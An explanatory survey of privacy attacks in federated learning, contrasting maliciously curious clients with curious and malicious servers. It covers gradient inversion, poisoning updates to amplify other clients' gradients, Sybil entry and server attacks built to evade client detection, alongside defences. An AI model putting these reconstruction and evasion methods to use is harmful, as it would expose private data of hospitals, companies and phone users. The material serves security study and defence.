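# Malicious curious clients in federated learning and how they differ from a curious server

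## Federated learning and what its updates can reveal

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without gathering the data in one place. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and sends out an improved model for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type, including passwords, are good training data but too sensitive to upload.

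Federated learning leaves records with the clients, so there is no central database to steal, but the updates can still reveal private data. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that the basic method has no formal privacy guarantee, and that someone who knows the previous model and one user's update can in some cases reconstruct one of that user's training examples. Much of the research on this problem assumes the attacker is at the server, where the updates arrive. But clients receive the combined model in every round they join, and a maliciously curious client (one that sends false updates in order to learn other clients' data) tries to exploit that.

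### One round of federated averaging

Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, at the start of round $t$. The server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches $b$ and, for each batch in turn, takes the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the batch. Its gradient $\nabla \ell$ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 such steps. It then uploads its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server computes a weighted average

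$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the chosen clients hold between them. The many local steps save communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with the ordinary distributed method, in which clients send a gradient after every step.

The averaging works only if all clients start from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad. When the two had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss than either network. The server therefore has to send every participating client the whole current model at the start of each round, so a client can inspect it without breaking into the server.

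In the simplest case each client takes a single step on all its data. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s gradient, the average above becomes $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} g_k$, and rearranging gives

$$\frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k.$$

The left side is the global update. Anyone who holds two successive models and knows the learning rate can compute it, and a client can then subtract its own share. If clients take several steps, the global update is a weighted sum of all the gradients they computed.

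Federations come in two very different sizes. The larger kind is cross-device, where the clients are phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that the population runs from a million to ten billion devices, that the server picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and that a given device will probably take part only once. Google's keyboard app Gboard is the best-known case. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model in production that learned from user data now comes from federated learning with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the model.

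A cross-silo federation has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, usually institutions, and each can join every round. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the project's own page, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly refined OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins bind other molecules, on more than 20,000 private structures in under ten weeks. Each company trained inside its own environment, and Apheris combined only the model parameters. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported in October 2025 that each company would train on 4,000 to 8,000 protein-drug pairs, and that the merged model would then go back to each company for another round. The result beat the strongest public model tested by 10 to 11 percentage points on two accuracy measures, and four companies have since begun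 a second project. These clients are competitors, and a client in such a federation can hold many successive models to which only a handful of others contributed, whereas a phone typically sees one model with hundreds or thousands of contributors.

### Why an update carries information about the data

In some models, a gradient directly reveals some of the data it was calculated from. For example, some text models have one weight per vocabulary word and an input that records only which words occur. A word the user never typed does not affect the loss, so its weight has a gradient of zero, and the non-zero entries show which words the user did type. McMahan and colleagues noted this in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning. Modern language models have a similar component, the embedding layer, which is a table that turns each word into a list of numbers. *Deep Leakage from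 Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) notes that only the rows for words in the training text receive a gradient. These rows alone do not give the order of the words.

An update can never contain more information than the data behind it, so McMahan and colleagues expected updates to reveal much less than raw data in general. This limit is weak reassurance, because a large model's update can contain many more numbers than the data it was computed from. One of the small networks in their experiments has 199,210 parameters and takes images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, so the gradient from a single image contains about 250 numbers for every pixel.

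For one common type of layer the input can be read off exactly. A linear (or fully connected) layer takes an input $x$ and computes $z = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of offsets, or biases. Its $i$-th output is $z_i = W_i x + b_i$, with $W_i$ the $i$-th row of the table. The loss $L$ depends on $W_i$ and $b_i$ only through $z_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

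Dividing the gradient of an output's weights by the gradient of its bias gives the input $x$. Suppose the input is $(2, 5, 1)$ and $\partial L / \partial z_i$ is $-0.3$. The observer sees $(-0.6, -1.5, -0.3)$ for the weights and $-0.3$ for the bias, and the division gives $(2, 5, 1)$. The observer needs only one output whose bias gradient is not zero, and doesn't have to guess or know anything about the rest of the network.

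Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this division works wherever the fully connected layer sits in a network. If every layer is fully connected, a single input can therefore always be recovered in full. Image classifiers usually begin with other kinds of layers and end with a fully connected one, so the division recovers only a processed summary of the picture.

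Batches get in the way, because the observer sees only the average gradient over all the inputs. As *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) explains, the same division then returns a combination of inputs:

$$\frac{\sum_j \delta_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j \delta_{ij}}, \qquad \delta_{ij} = \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial z_i},$$

where $j$ runs over the batch and $L_j$ is the loss on input $j$. Many networks follow the layer with a ReLU, a function that lets positive values through and turns negative ones into zero. An input that makes $z_i$ negative then has $\delta_{ij} = 0$ and drops out of both sums. If just one input in the batch makes $z_i$ positive, the division gives back that input exactly.

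### Gradient inversion as a search

Where division fails, an attacker can search for data that would explain the gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, write the general problem as

$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; \mathcal{D}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^*, y^*),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big) + \lambda\, \omega(x).$$

The attacker doesn't know the private inputs $x^*$ and labels $y^*$, but has observed their gradient and knows the model parameters $\theta$. The attacker fills $x$ and $y$ with random noise, computes the gradient this dummy data would produce, measures its distance $\mathcal{D}$ from the observed one, and adjusts the dummy data to reduce the distance. The term $\omega$ penalises implausible inputs, such as images with large jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Unlike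 ordinary training, gradient inversion changes the data while the model stays fixed.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the method, using squared distance and no penalty term. They recovered nearly exact images, including faces, and sentences that went from gibberish to almost word-for-word copies in 30 iterations. But the conditions were favorable, with very small batches, an untrained network, and smooth activation functions instead of the usual ReLU.

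Geiping and colleagues then showed that the attack also works under more realistic conditions. Gradients are small in a trained network, but their direction still depends on the image, so the attack matched their direction and ignored their size. It recovered recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, but the quality varied widely. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, while almost nothing could be recovered from one of a black swan. The attack could still recover several images from the averaged gradient of 100.

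The broader tests by Guo and colleagues are less alarming. They found the search to be the most practical kind of attack, since it needs no extra resources, but its results were unsatisfactory. The results get worse with large batches, high-resolution images, and well-trained models, in which different inputs produce similar gradients. They also derived an error bound that grows with the square root of batch size times resolution. The experiments deserve more weight than this bound, which assumes a search problem shaped like a single smooth bowl, a condition deep networks don't generally meet. Taking several local steps per round, the normal practice in federated averaging, already makes the attack harder because the attacker sees only the sum of many gradients, most of them computed at intermediate parameters that never left the client.

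All three teams assumed an attacker who holds a single client's gradient or update. The server has that access, but another client sees only the combined updates.

### What attackers want and how they behave

Researchers classify attacks on training data by what the attacker learns. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as a known patient's scan, was in the training data. In property inference, the attacker learns a trait of the data that may be unrelated to the model's task, such as whether a person in a face-recognition set wears a hat. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the records themselves, for example by gradient inversion.

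An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol exactly and tries to learn private data from whatever it receives. A malicious party may also break the protocol: a malicious server might send clients a doctored model, and a malicious client might upload an update that did not come from training. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, whether because of a fault or on purpose. Work on Byzantine clients mostly concerns sabotage, and Avent and colleagues discuss attacks on the model's performance and attacks on users' privacy in separate chapters. A maliciously curious client belongs in both, since it breaks the protocol, as a saboteur does, in order to learn private data.

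### Secure aggregation, robust aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but nothing else about any individual update. In a common version, pairs of clients agree on random masks that cancel when the updates are added. If one hospital's update is 3 and another's is 4, the first might add 50 and the second subtract 50. The server receives 53 and −46, can't recover either update from its masked value, and adds them to get 7. The protocol is meant to stop the server, or an intruder on it, from examining a single client's update.

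Robust aggregation is meant to stop sabotage and keep the model usable even when some clients are Byzantine. A plain average gives each client unlimited influence. If nine clients send values near 1 and a tenth sends 1,000, the average is about 101, while the median stays near 1. Some servers therefore take the median of each parameter. Others use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, or Krum, which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours.

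Differential privacy (DP) limits what anyone can infer about one person from the output of a computation, by adding random noise. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$ and every pair of adjacent datasets $D$ and $D'$,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Adjacent datasets differ in one protected unit, which may be a single record or everything one client holds. Protecting the whole client gives a stronger guarantee, since one person may contribute thousands of records. Smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean the output depends less on that unit. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives $\varepsilon = 8.9$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$ for the Spanish Gboard model of 2022. Leaving aside the tiny $\delta$,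 an outcome can be up to about 7,300 times as likely on one dataset as on an adjacent one. This is a weak worst-case bound, though actual leakage may be far lower.

The usual way to apply DP in federated learning is to shrink any client's update that exceeds a set length, add up the results and then add Gaussian noise to the total. In central DP a trusted server does this, and Xu and Zhang describe Gboard's system as central DP. In local DP each client adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust the server. The noise from every client accumulates in the total and reduces accuracy, and systems that use local DP have tended to need very large numbers of participants to compensate.

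## The attacker defined and set beside the curious server

In June 2025, Yue, Jin, Wong and Dai introduced the term "maliciously curious client" for a client that tries to obtain other clients' training data by uploading manipulated updates instead of the ones its own data would produce. It acts alone and does not change the model's architecture or control the server, which honestly combines the updates it receives. Like every client, it receives the global models, but it also knows how many clients take part and how large their batches are. If the server excludes it, it can rejoin under a new identity.

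The two numbers matter because the attacker has to separate other people's contributions from its own. If $N$ clients with equal weights each take one step, the global update $G$ is the average of their gradients. The attacker, whose own upload was $g_a$, computes

$$G - \frac{1}{N}\, g_a = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k \neq a} g_k .$$

The attacker subtracts its own share from the global update, leaving the residual update, which came from the other clients. With four clients, a global update of 5 and an attacker who sent 8, the attacker's share is 8/4 = 2. The residual is 5 − 2 = 3, a quarter of the other three clients' total of 12. An attacker with the wrong number of clients, $N$, would leave some of its own false update in the residual. The batch size determines how many dummy inputs the gradient-inversion search must fill in. Three honest clients with eight images each contribute 24 images to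 one residual.

A false update can't help the attacker in the round it is sent, because an upload in round $t$ changes the next model, $w_{t+1}$. The honest clients then train on $w_{t+1}$, and their reaction appears in the difference between $w_{t+1}$ and $w_{t+2}$. The attacker therefore needs successive models, which phones rarely get. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) rated every kind of attack on training data that it reviewed as feasible in federations of businesses but not in federations of consumers. The assumption about new identities fits phones better. A phone's owner could plausibly register again, but a pharmaceutical company that its partners had expelled could hardly come back as someone else. Few federations are likely to give an attacker both successive models and new identities.

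### Four attackers compared

An attacker can be at the server or among the clients, and can either just watch or also interfere, which gives four cases.

| | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Curious client | Maliciously curious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Each client's update in every round, or only the sum under secure aggregation | The same, computed on models it has altered | The global models in rounds it joins, and so the combined update | The same, after its own upload has shifted the model |
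| What it can change | Nothing | The model each client receives and the choice of clients | Nothing | Its own update, and through it the next global model |
| Whom it can single out | Any client, unless secure aggregation hides individual updates | Any client, in some attacks even under secure aggregation | Nobody, though it can test whether a record it holds is in the others' data | A class of data or a record it holds, but usually not a person |
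| What would expose it | Nothing in its behaviour | Clients that inspect the model they receive | Nothing in its behaviour | Server checks on its uploads, or poor accuracy on the targeted class |

Without secure aggregation, the honest-but-curious server knows who sent which update, so it can pick one hospital and study that hospital's updates round after round. The other participants can't notice, because the server only does extra computation in private on messages it receives anyway.

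Secure aggregation removes most of the server's advantage, leaving it with little more than any client can work out from two successive models. A client can also subtract its own contribution, which the server can't do. But as Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a client can inspect only what it receives in the rounds it joins, and the server controls which rounds those are. Even so, Wilson's *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* shows that one honest-but-curious client can reconstruct other clients' images just by observing consecutive updates.

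*Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of gradient inversion, describes two ways a malicious server can get around secure aggregation and recover a client's individual update. The server can send every client except the victim a model that yields only zero gradients, so that the sum equals the victim's update. Or it can fill the rest of the round with fake clients, whose updates it knows, and subtract those updates from the sum. A server that alters the model risks detection, however, because its victims receive the altered model. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), earlier work has shown that clients can detect such changes by inspecting the model or its gradients. Researchers who design these attacks now treat detection as a constraint. In *MAUI* (2025), an attack on federated fine-tuning, the server may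 send any parameters in any round, provided that they pass the clients' anomaly detection.

The maliciously curious client can change only its own upload, which affects other clients through the global model. An honest server sends every client the same model, so the attacker can't target one of them, but it can target a type of data. In *Client-side Gradient Inversion Against Federated Learning from Poisoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker chooses a class, such as one diagnosis in a medical model, and pushes the shared model towards large errors on it. Honest clients with examples of that class then produce large gradients, which dominate the combined update. The journal version, *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (2025), states that the attacker does not choose a particular sample, because it knows nothing about the other clients' data.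 It recovers whatever examples of the class turn up. But a class can correspond to one person, as in a face-recognition model with one class per individual, and in a federation of two the residual update comes entirely from the other client.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured all four positions on the same models. They used membership inference, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Four participants trained each model together. The curious attackers only collected models or updates. The malicious client took a record $x$ and moved its parameters $W$ the wrong way on it, adding the gradient where training would subtract it:

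$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma\, \frac{\partial L_x}{\partial W},$$

where $L_x$ is the loss on $x$ and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. After the upload, the shared model is worse on $x$. If another participant has $x$ in its training data, that participant's own training sharply corrects the error. If nobody has it, nothing in particular pulls the error back down, and over repeated rounds the two cases drift apart. The malicious server used the same trick and also isolated its target, by withholding the other participants' contributions from it.

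| Membership inference accuracy | Curious server | Malicious server | Curious client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (AlexNet) | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| Photographs (DenseNet) | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Hospital discharge records | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Interfering with training raised the client's attack accuracy by three to five percentage points and the server's by five to ten. The malicious client never did better than a server that only watched, although the two tied on the hospital records. These comparisons are more reliable for ranking the attackers than for measuring the threat, because the attackers trained on thousands of records they already knew to be in the training data, and the participants' datasets overlapped in the photograph experiments. Nasr and colleagues also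 tested the active attacks on samples of 100 members and 100 non-members, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. The client's attack becomes less accurate quickly as a federation grows. In one set of tests, a curious client's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five.

### How the attacker differs from a Byzantine client

Research on Byzantine clients often assumes that the attacker already knows every benign update, which makes for a hard test of a defence. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, show how much that knowledge is worth. Suppose the server adds up the updates $\delta_k$ with weights $\alpha_k$, and the attacker wants the total to equal some vector $T$. It sends

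$$\delta_a = \frac{1}{\alpha_a}\Big(T - \sum_{k \neq a} \alpha_k\, \delta_k\Big),$$

and the total is $T$, whatever the others did. With three equally weighted clients, honest updates of 2 and 4 and a desired average of 10, the attacker sends 24.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the other clients' updates, since clients in a typical federation don't see them. But an attacker can estimate the sum of those updates by subtracting its own contribution from a previous round's total. The estimate is good when training has nearly converged, because updates then change little from one round to the next.

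Full knowledge of the benign updates is a generous assumption for a saboteur, but for a maliciously curious client it would remove the problem. A client that already held each benign update could run gradient inversion on them one at a time, as a curious server does, and would have no reason to poison anything. The threat model of Yue and colleagues therefore allows the attacker far less knowledge than much of the Byzantine literature does, even though both kinds of attacker can upload false updates. The attacker gets only the residual update, one round late.

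A saboteur succeeds once the model is broken or biased, while a spy needs the honest clients to keep training and has to stay in the federation long enough to read the result. Some saboteurs work under similarly tight limits. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe earlier poisoning attacks in which a single client with no accomplices tried to make the model misclassify one chosen input. That attacker resembles the maliciously curious client in almost everything except its goal.

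### Client attackers before 2025

The idea of a participant who poisons a shared model to spy on the others is almost as old as federated learning. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, built such an attack with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. They saw that a participant can use the shared model as the discriminator, because the server keeps sending it the latest version.

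In one example, the victim holds images of handwritten 3s and 1s, and the attacker has only 1s. The attacker copies the shared model and trains a generator to produce images that the model classifies as 3s. It falsely labels these fakes as a class it has invented, trains on them and uploads the result. The shared model now confuses 3s with the invented class. When the victim next trains, its updates must change the model more to separate real 3s from the fakes, so the shared model learns finer detail about what a 3 looks like. The attacker downloads the improved model, improves the generator and starts again.

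This participant sends poisoned updates and studies the shared model without compromising the server, so it is a maliciously curious client, though it is not called one. Its generator produces typical members of a class, which reveal less than actual training examples. Hitaj and colleagues accepted that typical medical records might reveal nothing about any patient. The method is more intrusive on faces. They tested it on 400 photographs of 40 people, with one class per person, so a typical member of a class looks like that person. Lyu and colleagues point out that the attack assumes a single participant supplies all the data for the class, and that the images resemble the real data only if all members of the class are alike. Both conditions held for the faces, but neither is common in practice.

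Hitaj and colleagues also saw that secure aggregation leaves a gap. The security model that Google's researchers had published for it included only one adversary, Google itself inspecting individual updates, and left out attacks by an ordinary user on another user.

Two years later, Nasr and colleagues studied a participant who attacked actively, but their attacker inferred membership and did not recover records. The definition was largely settled by 2020. Lyu and colleagues described a malicious adversary as one that tries to learn honest participants' private states and may deviate from the protocol in any way. They said participants could infer typical members of a class, membership and unrelated properties of the data. They listed only the server as able to recover the actual training inputs and labels.

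Researchers soon relaxed that view. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) lists an honest-but-curious client among the possible users of gradient inversion. In September 2023, Wei and colleagues combined the two lines of work, using poisoning to enlarge the gradients of interest and gradient inversion to turn them into images. They claimed to be the first to show that a client with limited knowledge could recover training samples from the global model. In the journal version, they claim more specifically to have the first client-side gradient inversion that works on a large batch, and concede that earlier client-side attacks needed unrealistically small batches.

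Surveys were slow to include such an attacker. Shi and colleagues sort gradient inversion attacks by threat model into those of an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server and a malicious client, with no class for a client that only observes. They compare eight attacks by malicious participants in detail, and a client carries out only one, that of Wei and colleagues. Another of the eight involves clients, but these are fake devices working for the server. The survey mentions the attack by Hitaj and colleagues only in passing, among generative refinements of the usual inversion search, although the attacker was a client. This is understandable in a survey of gradient inversion, since Hitaj and colleagues never inverted a gradient, but it shows how easily a classification by technique can obscure who is attacking.

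Other work covers malicious clients but overlooks those that attack the model in order to spy. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a broad survey of privacy attacks, includes curious clients, but its malicious clients are saboteurs. *VFEFL* (2025), a cryptographic defence, assumes a server that may try gradient inversion and malicious clients that damage the model and learn an honest client's secrets only by colluding with others. *No Vandalism* (2024), also a defence, comes closer because it treats every client as curious and allows some to poison the model and to collude to infer other clients' data, though it lists the poisoning and the spying as separate attacks.

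Cryptography already had categories that suit this attacker. *SoK* (2024), a review of verifiable federated learning among institutions, repeats the standard definition of a malicious party as one that may follow any strategy to obtain greater benefits, which covers spying as well as sabotage. It adds a "forger", who may submit forged data but otherwise follows the protocol. The attacker described by Hitaj and colleagues closely fits the definition of a forger, since it trained on mislabelled fake data but uploaded the agreed number of parameters on schedule.

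Yue and colleagues present their work as a first, but the claim holds only on a narrow reading. Hitaj and colleagues in 2017 and Nasr and colleagues in 2019 had already described attacks in which a client manipulates its updates to learn about other clients' data. Wei and colleagues had also combined client poisoning with gradient inversion almost two years before Yue and colleagues. However, the attacker in Wei and colleagues' work may control several clients, while Yue and colleagues isolate one client with no accomplices and give it a name and an explicit threat model. Their more distinctive contribution is their report that some standard protections against sabotage and leakage can improve this attacker's reconstructions.

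## How an attacker gets in and why it is hard to notice

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, call a compromised server a strong and somewhat unrealistic threat because servers usually run in controlled environments, while adversarial clients are "easier to introduce and harder to detect". This comparison only makes sense for servers that actively misbehave, because a controlled environment keeps outsiders away from a server but does not stop a curious operator. Even then, it holds only in some federations.

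### Getting in

A federation that anyone can join is the easiest target. Free emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, let an attacker run many clients on one machine and control each of them completely (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024, *Fake or Compromised?*). Posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack. Mozaffari and colleagues think the protections in Gboard and Apple's Siri would keep out large numbers of fake clients. Federations that run on third-party software, or that train on the users of social networks with many fake accounts, are more exposed.

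If the operator checks devices, the attacker needs real ones. It can take over other people's devices through malware or phishing, or buy access to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that each device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred runs the relevant app. An attacker would then pay $10,000 for 100 compromised clients, compared with $100 for 100 fake ones.

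Hijacking real devices costs more than creating fake clients, but it gives saboteurs real data that helps them design better poison. In one test, attackers who made up 10% of the clients cut an image classifier's accuracy to 33% with compromised clients and to 49% with fake ones. A spy gains much less from hijacking devices, because it wants the global model, and a fake client receives the same one as a genuine client. Fake clients also leave fewer honest updates mixed together. If 100 clients train in a round and the attacker runs 60 of them, it can subtract its 60 updates from the combined update, leaving a residual from only 40 honest clients. The attacker in Yue and colleagues' work acts alone and lacks this advantage.

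Institutions choose their partners, so a stranger can't simply enrol in a federation of banks, but an invited member can study the models it receives without having to break in. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider sabotage by manipulated updates unlikely to be a major risk in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Contracts are a weaker deterrent against a member that only studies the models, because this leaves little for anyone to discover.

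*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information, and that gradient inversion, though not trivial, could expose a participant's private data. As a result, the pilot was not extended. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as projects assess the specific risks.

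### How many clients are malicious

Estimates of the share of malicious clients differ by a factor of several thousand. When Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed the literature on sabotage, attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were compromised, and defence papers up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would have meant 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered at most 0.1% plausible for attackers who can only alter the data on a device, and at most 0.01%, which would still be 100,000 Gboard phones, for attackers who break into the device and alter its updates directly.

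The lower figure is the relevant one for a spy. An app makes predictions with a different model from the one in training, so an attacker has to break into the device to see the model being trained. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, and the attacker must then unlock it. The attacker also has to evade antivirus software and Android's own checks, and keep its code working as the app changes. They add that a team capable of all this could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. That argument is weaker against a spy, because the data it wants is on phones outside its botnet.

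These estimates came from earlier surveys and discussions with experts. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they were well informed but had an interest in the answer. Later figures don't come from counting attackers in a working system either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue for testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients, a range they take from earlier experiments. *OptiGradTrust* (2025), a defence against Byzantine clients, describes a threat model with up to 30% malicious clients as realistic. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) considers 40% unlikely in real federations.

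All of them also concern how much of the average an attacker controls, which matters for sabotage. How often the attacker receives the model matters more for spying.

### The odds of being selected

An attacker needs the global model from two successive rounds to compute a global update. If the server draws 1,000 of 1,000,000 devices at random for each round, a device has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking part in a given round and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of taking part in two given successive rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, its chance of ever taking part in two in a row is only about 1 in 1,000.

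Devices that work together can share the models they receive, so it is enough if any one of them is drawn each time. With $m$ such devices, the chance that at least one is drawn in a given round is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^m .$$

For $m = 1{,}000$ this is 63%, and for two given successive rounds it is $0.63^2$, or about 40%. An attacker that wants to poison the model and then observe the reaction needs a third round.

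| Devices the attacker controls | Share of all devices | Drawn in a given round | Drawn in two successive rounds | Drawn in three successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 40% | 25% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

If the attacker controls 0.01% of devices, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, it has 100 devices and a 0.9% chance of getting any particular pair of rounds. If any pair will do, it can expect about nine in 1,000 rounds. Each pair would reveal only the combined update of roughly 1,000 clients, which is very hard to invert.

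Random selection weakens saboteurs as well. Chen and colleagues consider a federation of 100 clients in which the server draws 10 per round. To be 99% certain of having at least four of their clients in a round, attackers need to control 71 of the 100. Many published attacks avoid this problem by assuming that the same malicious clients take part in every round.

The claim that bad clients are easier to introduce is most true of open federations, where almost anyone can add a phone but one phone learns very little. An institution has to be admitted by its partners, but then sees everything that a client can see. In a ten-member federation of institutions, the server normally uses every member in every round, so a dishonest member would always be present.

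### What the server can notice

A curious client sends nothing abnormal, so no check on its uploads can expose it. A poisoning client sends false updates, but the server can't easily tell them from unusual honest ones, because honest updates already differ. Chen and colleagues give the example of hospitals, whose data differ because patients with different illnesses choose different hospitals. Small hospitals also have higher rates of misdiagnosis. On phones, slower devices get through less training in the time available. If nine general hospitals send values near 1 for some parameter and an honest cancer centre sends 6, its value looks exactly the same as a 6 sent by a poisoner.

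Secure aggregation makes checking even harder, since the server sees only the sum. It is less common than the research literature suggests. Chen and colleagues list nine federated learning platforms from industry. Four offer secure aggregation, and three others offer related cryptography that can also hide updates. Only two of the nine list any aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients. So on many platforms the server could look at each update but by default just averages them.

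A server that checks its clients can catch many of those sabotaging training. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, the server builds a synthetic dataset from the global models of past rounds and uses it to identify malicious clients. The method found most of them even when they made up 40% of the federation.

The other warning sign is the model's accuracy. Crude poisoning is easy to notice. The harshest method that Yue and colleagues tried cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 81.4% to 48.1%. Smaller losses are harder to spot because the operator doesn't know how good the model would have been without the attacker. In an example from Shejwalkar and colleagues, a model that would have reached 85% reaches only 78% to 82%, and its operator may take this for the best achievable result. Some poisoning barely affects ordinary accuracy, which is why *CARVY-FL* (2026)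 takes backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only on chosen inputs, as its main threat. Under secure aggregation, the server can see from a fall in accuracy that something is wrong, but not which client caused it.

### What clients can notice about a malicious server

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) concluded that clients could detect every attack published up to then in which a malicious server changes the model.

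Some attacks rely on the division from the first section, which recovers the input to a fully connected layer. To use it on an image classifier, the server must get the image to that layer unchanged. It can add a new layer at the front, which is easy to notice, or set the earlier layers to pass the image through. In a common 18-layer network, the second option means changing 98% of the weights to values that never occur naturally.

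Another group suppresses the gradients of all examples but one, so that the average over a batch is nearly the gradient of a single example. To detect this, Garov and colleagues compare, within each layer $W$, the largest gradient from any one example with all the others together:

$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W} \frac{\max_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert - \max_i \lVert g_i(W) \rVert},$$

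where $g_i(W)$ is the gradient for layer $W$ from example $i$ and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is its length. Suppose the four examples in a batch have gradients of length 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in some layer. The ratio is 1.1/2.7, or about 0.4. If the server has suppressed three of them, so that the lengths are 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is 10/0.3, or about 33. A client can calculate this before it uploads anything and sit out the round if the value is high. In the tests, whenever the attack worked the value was unusually high, and when Garov and colleagues weakened the attack enough to hide it, the attack failed.

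They then built an attack, SEER, that avoids both checks. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which picks out the one image in a batch with a chosen property, such as being the darkest. Nobody edits the weights by hand, and the images are separated inside the decoder, which the client never sees. SEER recovered images from batches of up to 512 and also worked under secure aggregation.

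Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, replied that SEER depends on conditions that real federations seldom meet. It needs clients to take a single local step, and it needs batch normalisation, which rescales each image's values using the rest of the batch. Federated systems often avoid batch normalisation because it makes training less stable. Wang and Li propose a statistical check on the model's parameters before training begins, and argue that attacks by malicious servers can be powerful or well hidden but not both. They also found that the earlier check, D-SNR, missed one attack that adds a conspicuous layer. D-SNR stayed close to zero because the attack recovers many images at once and no single gradient dominates.

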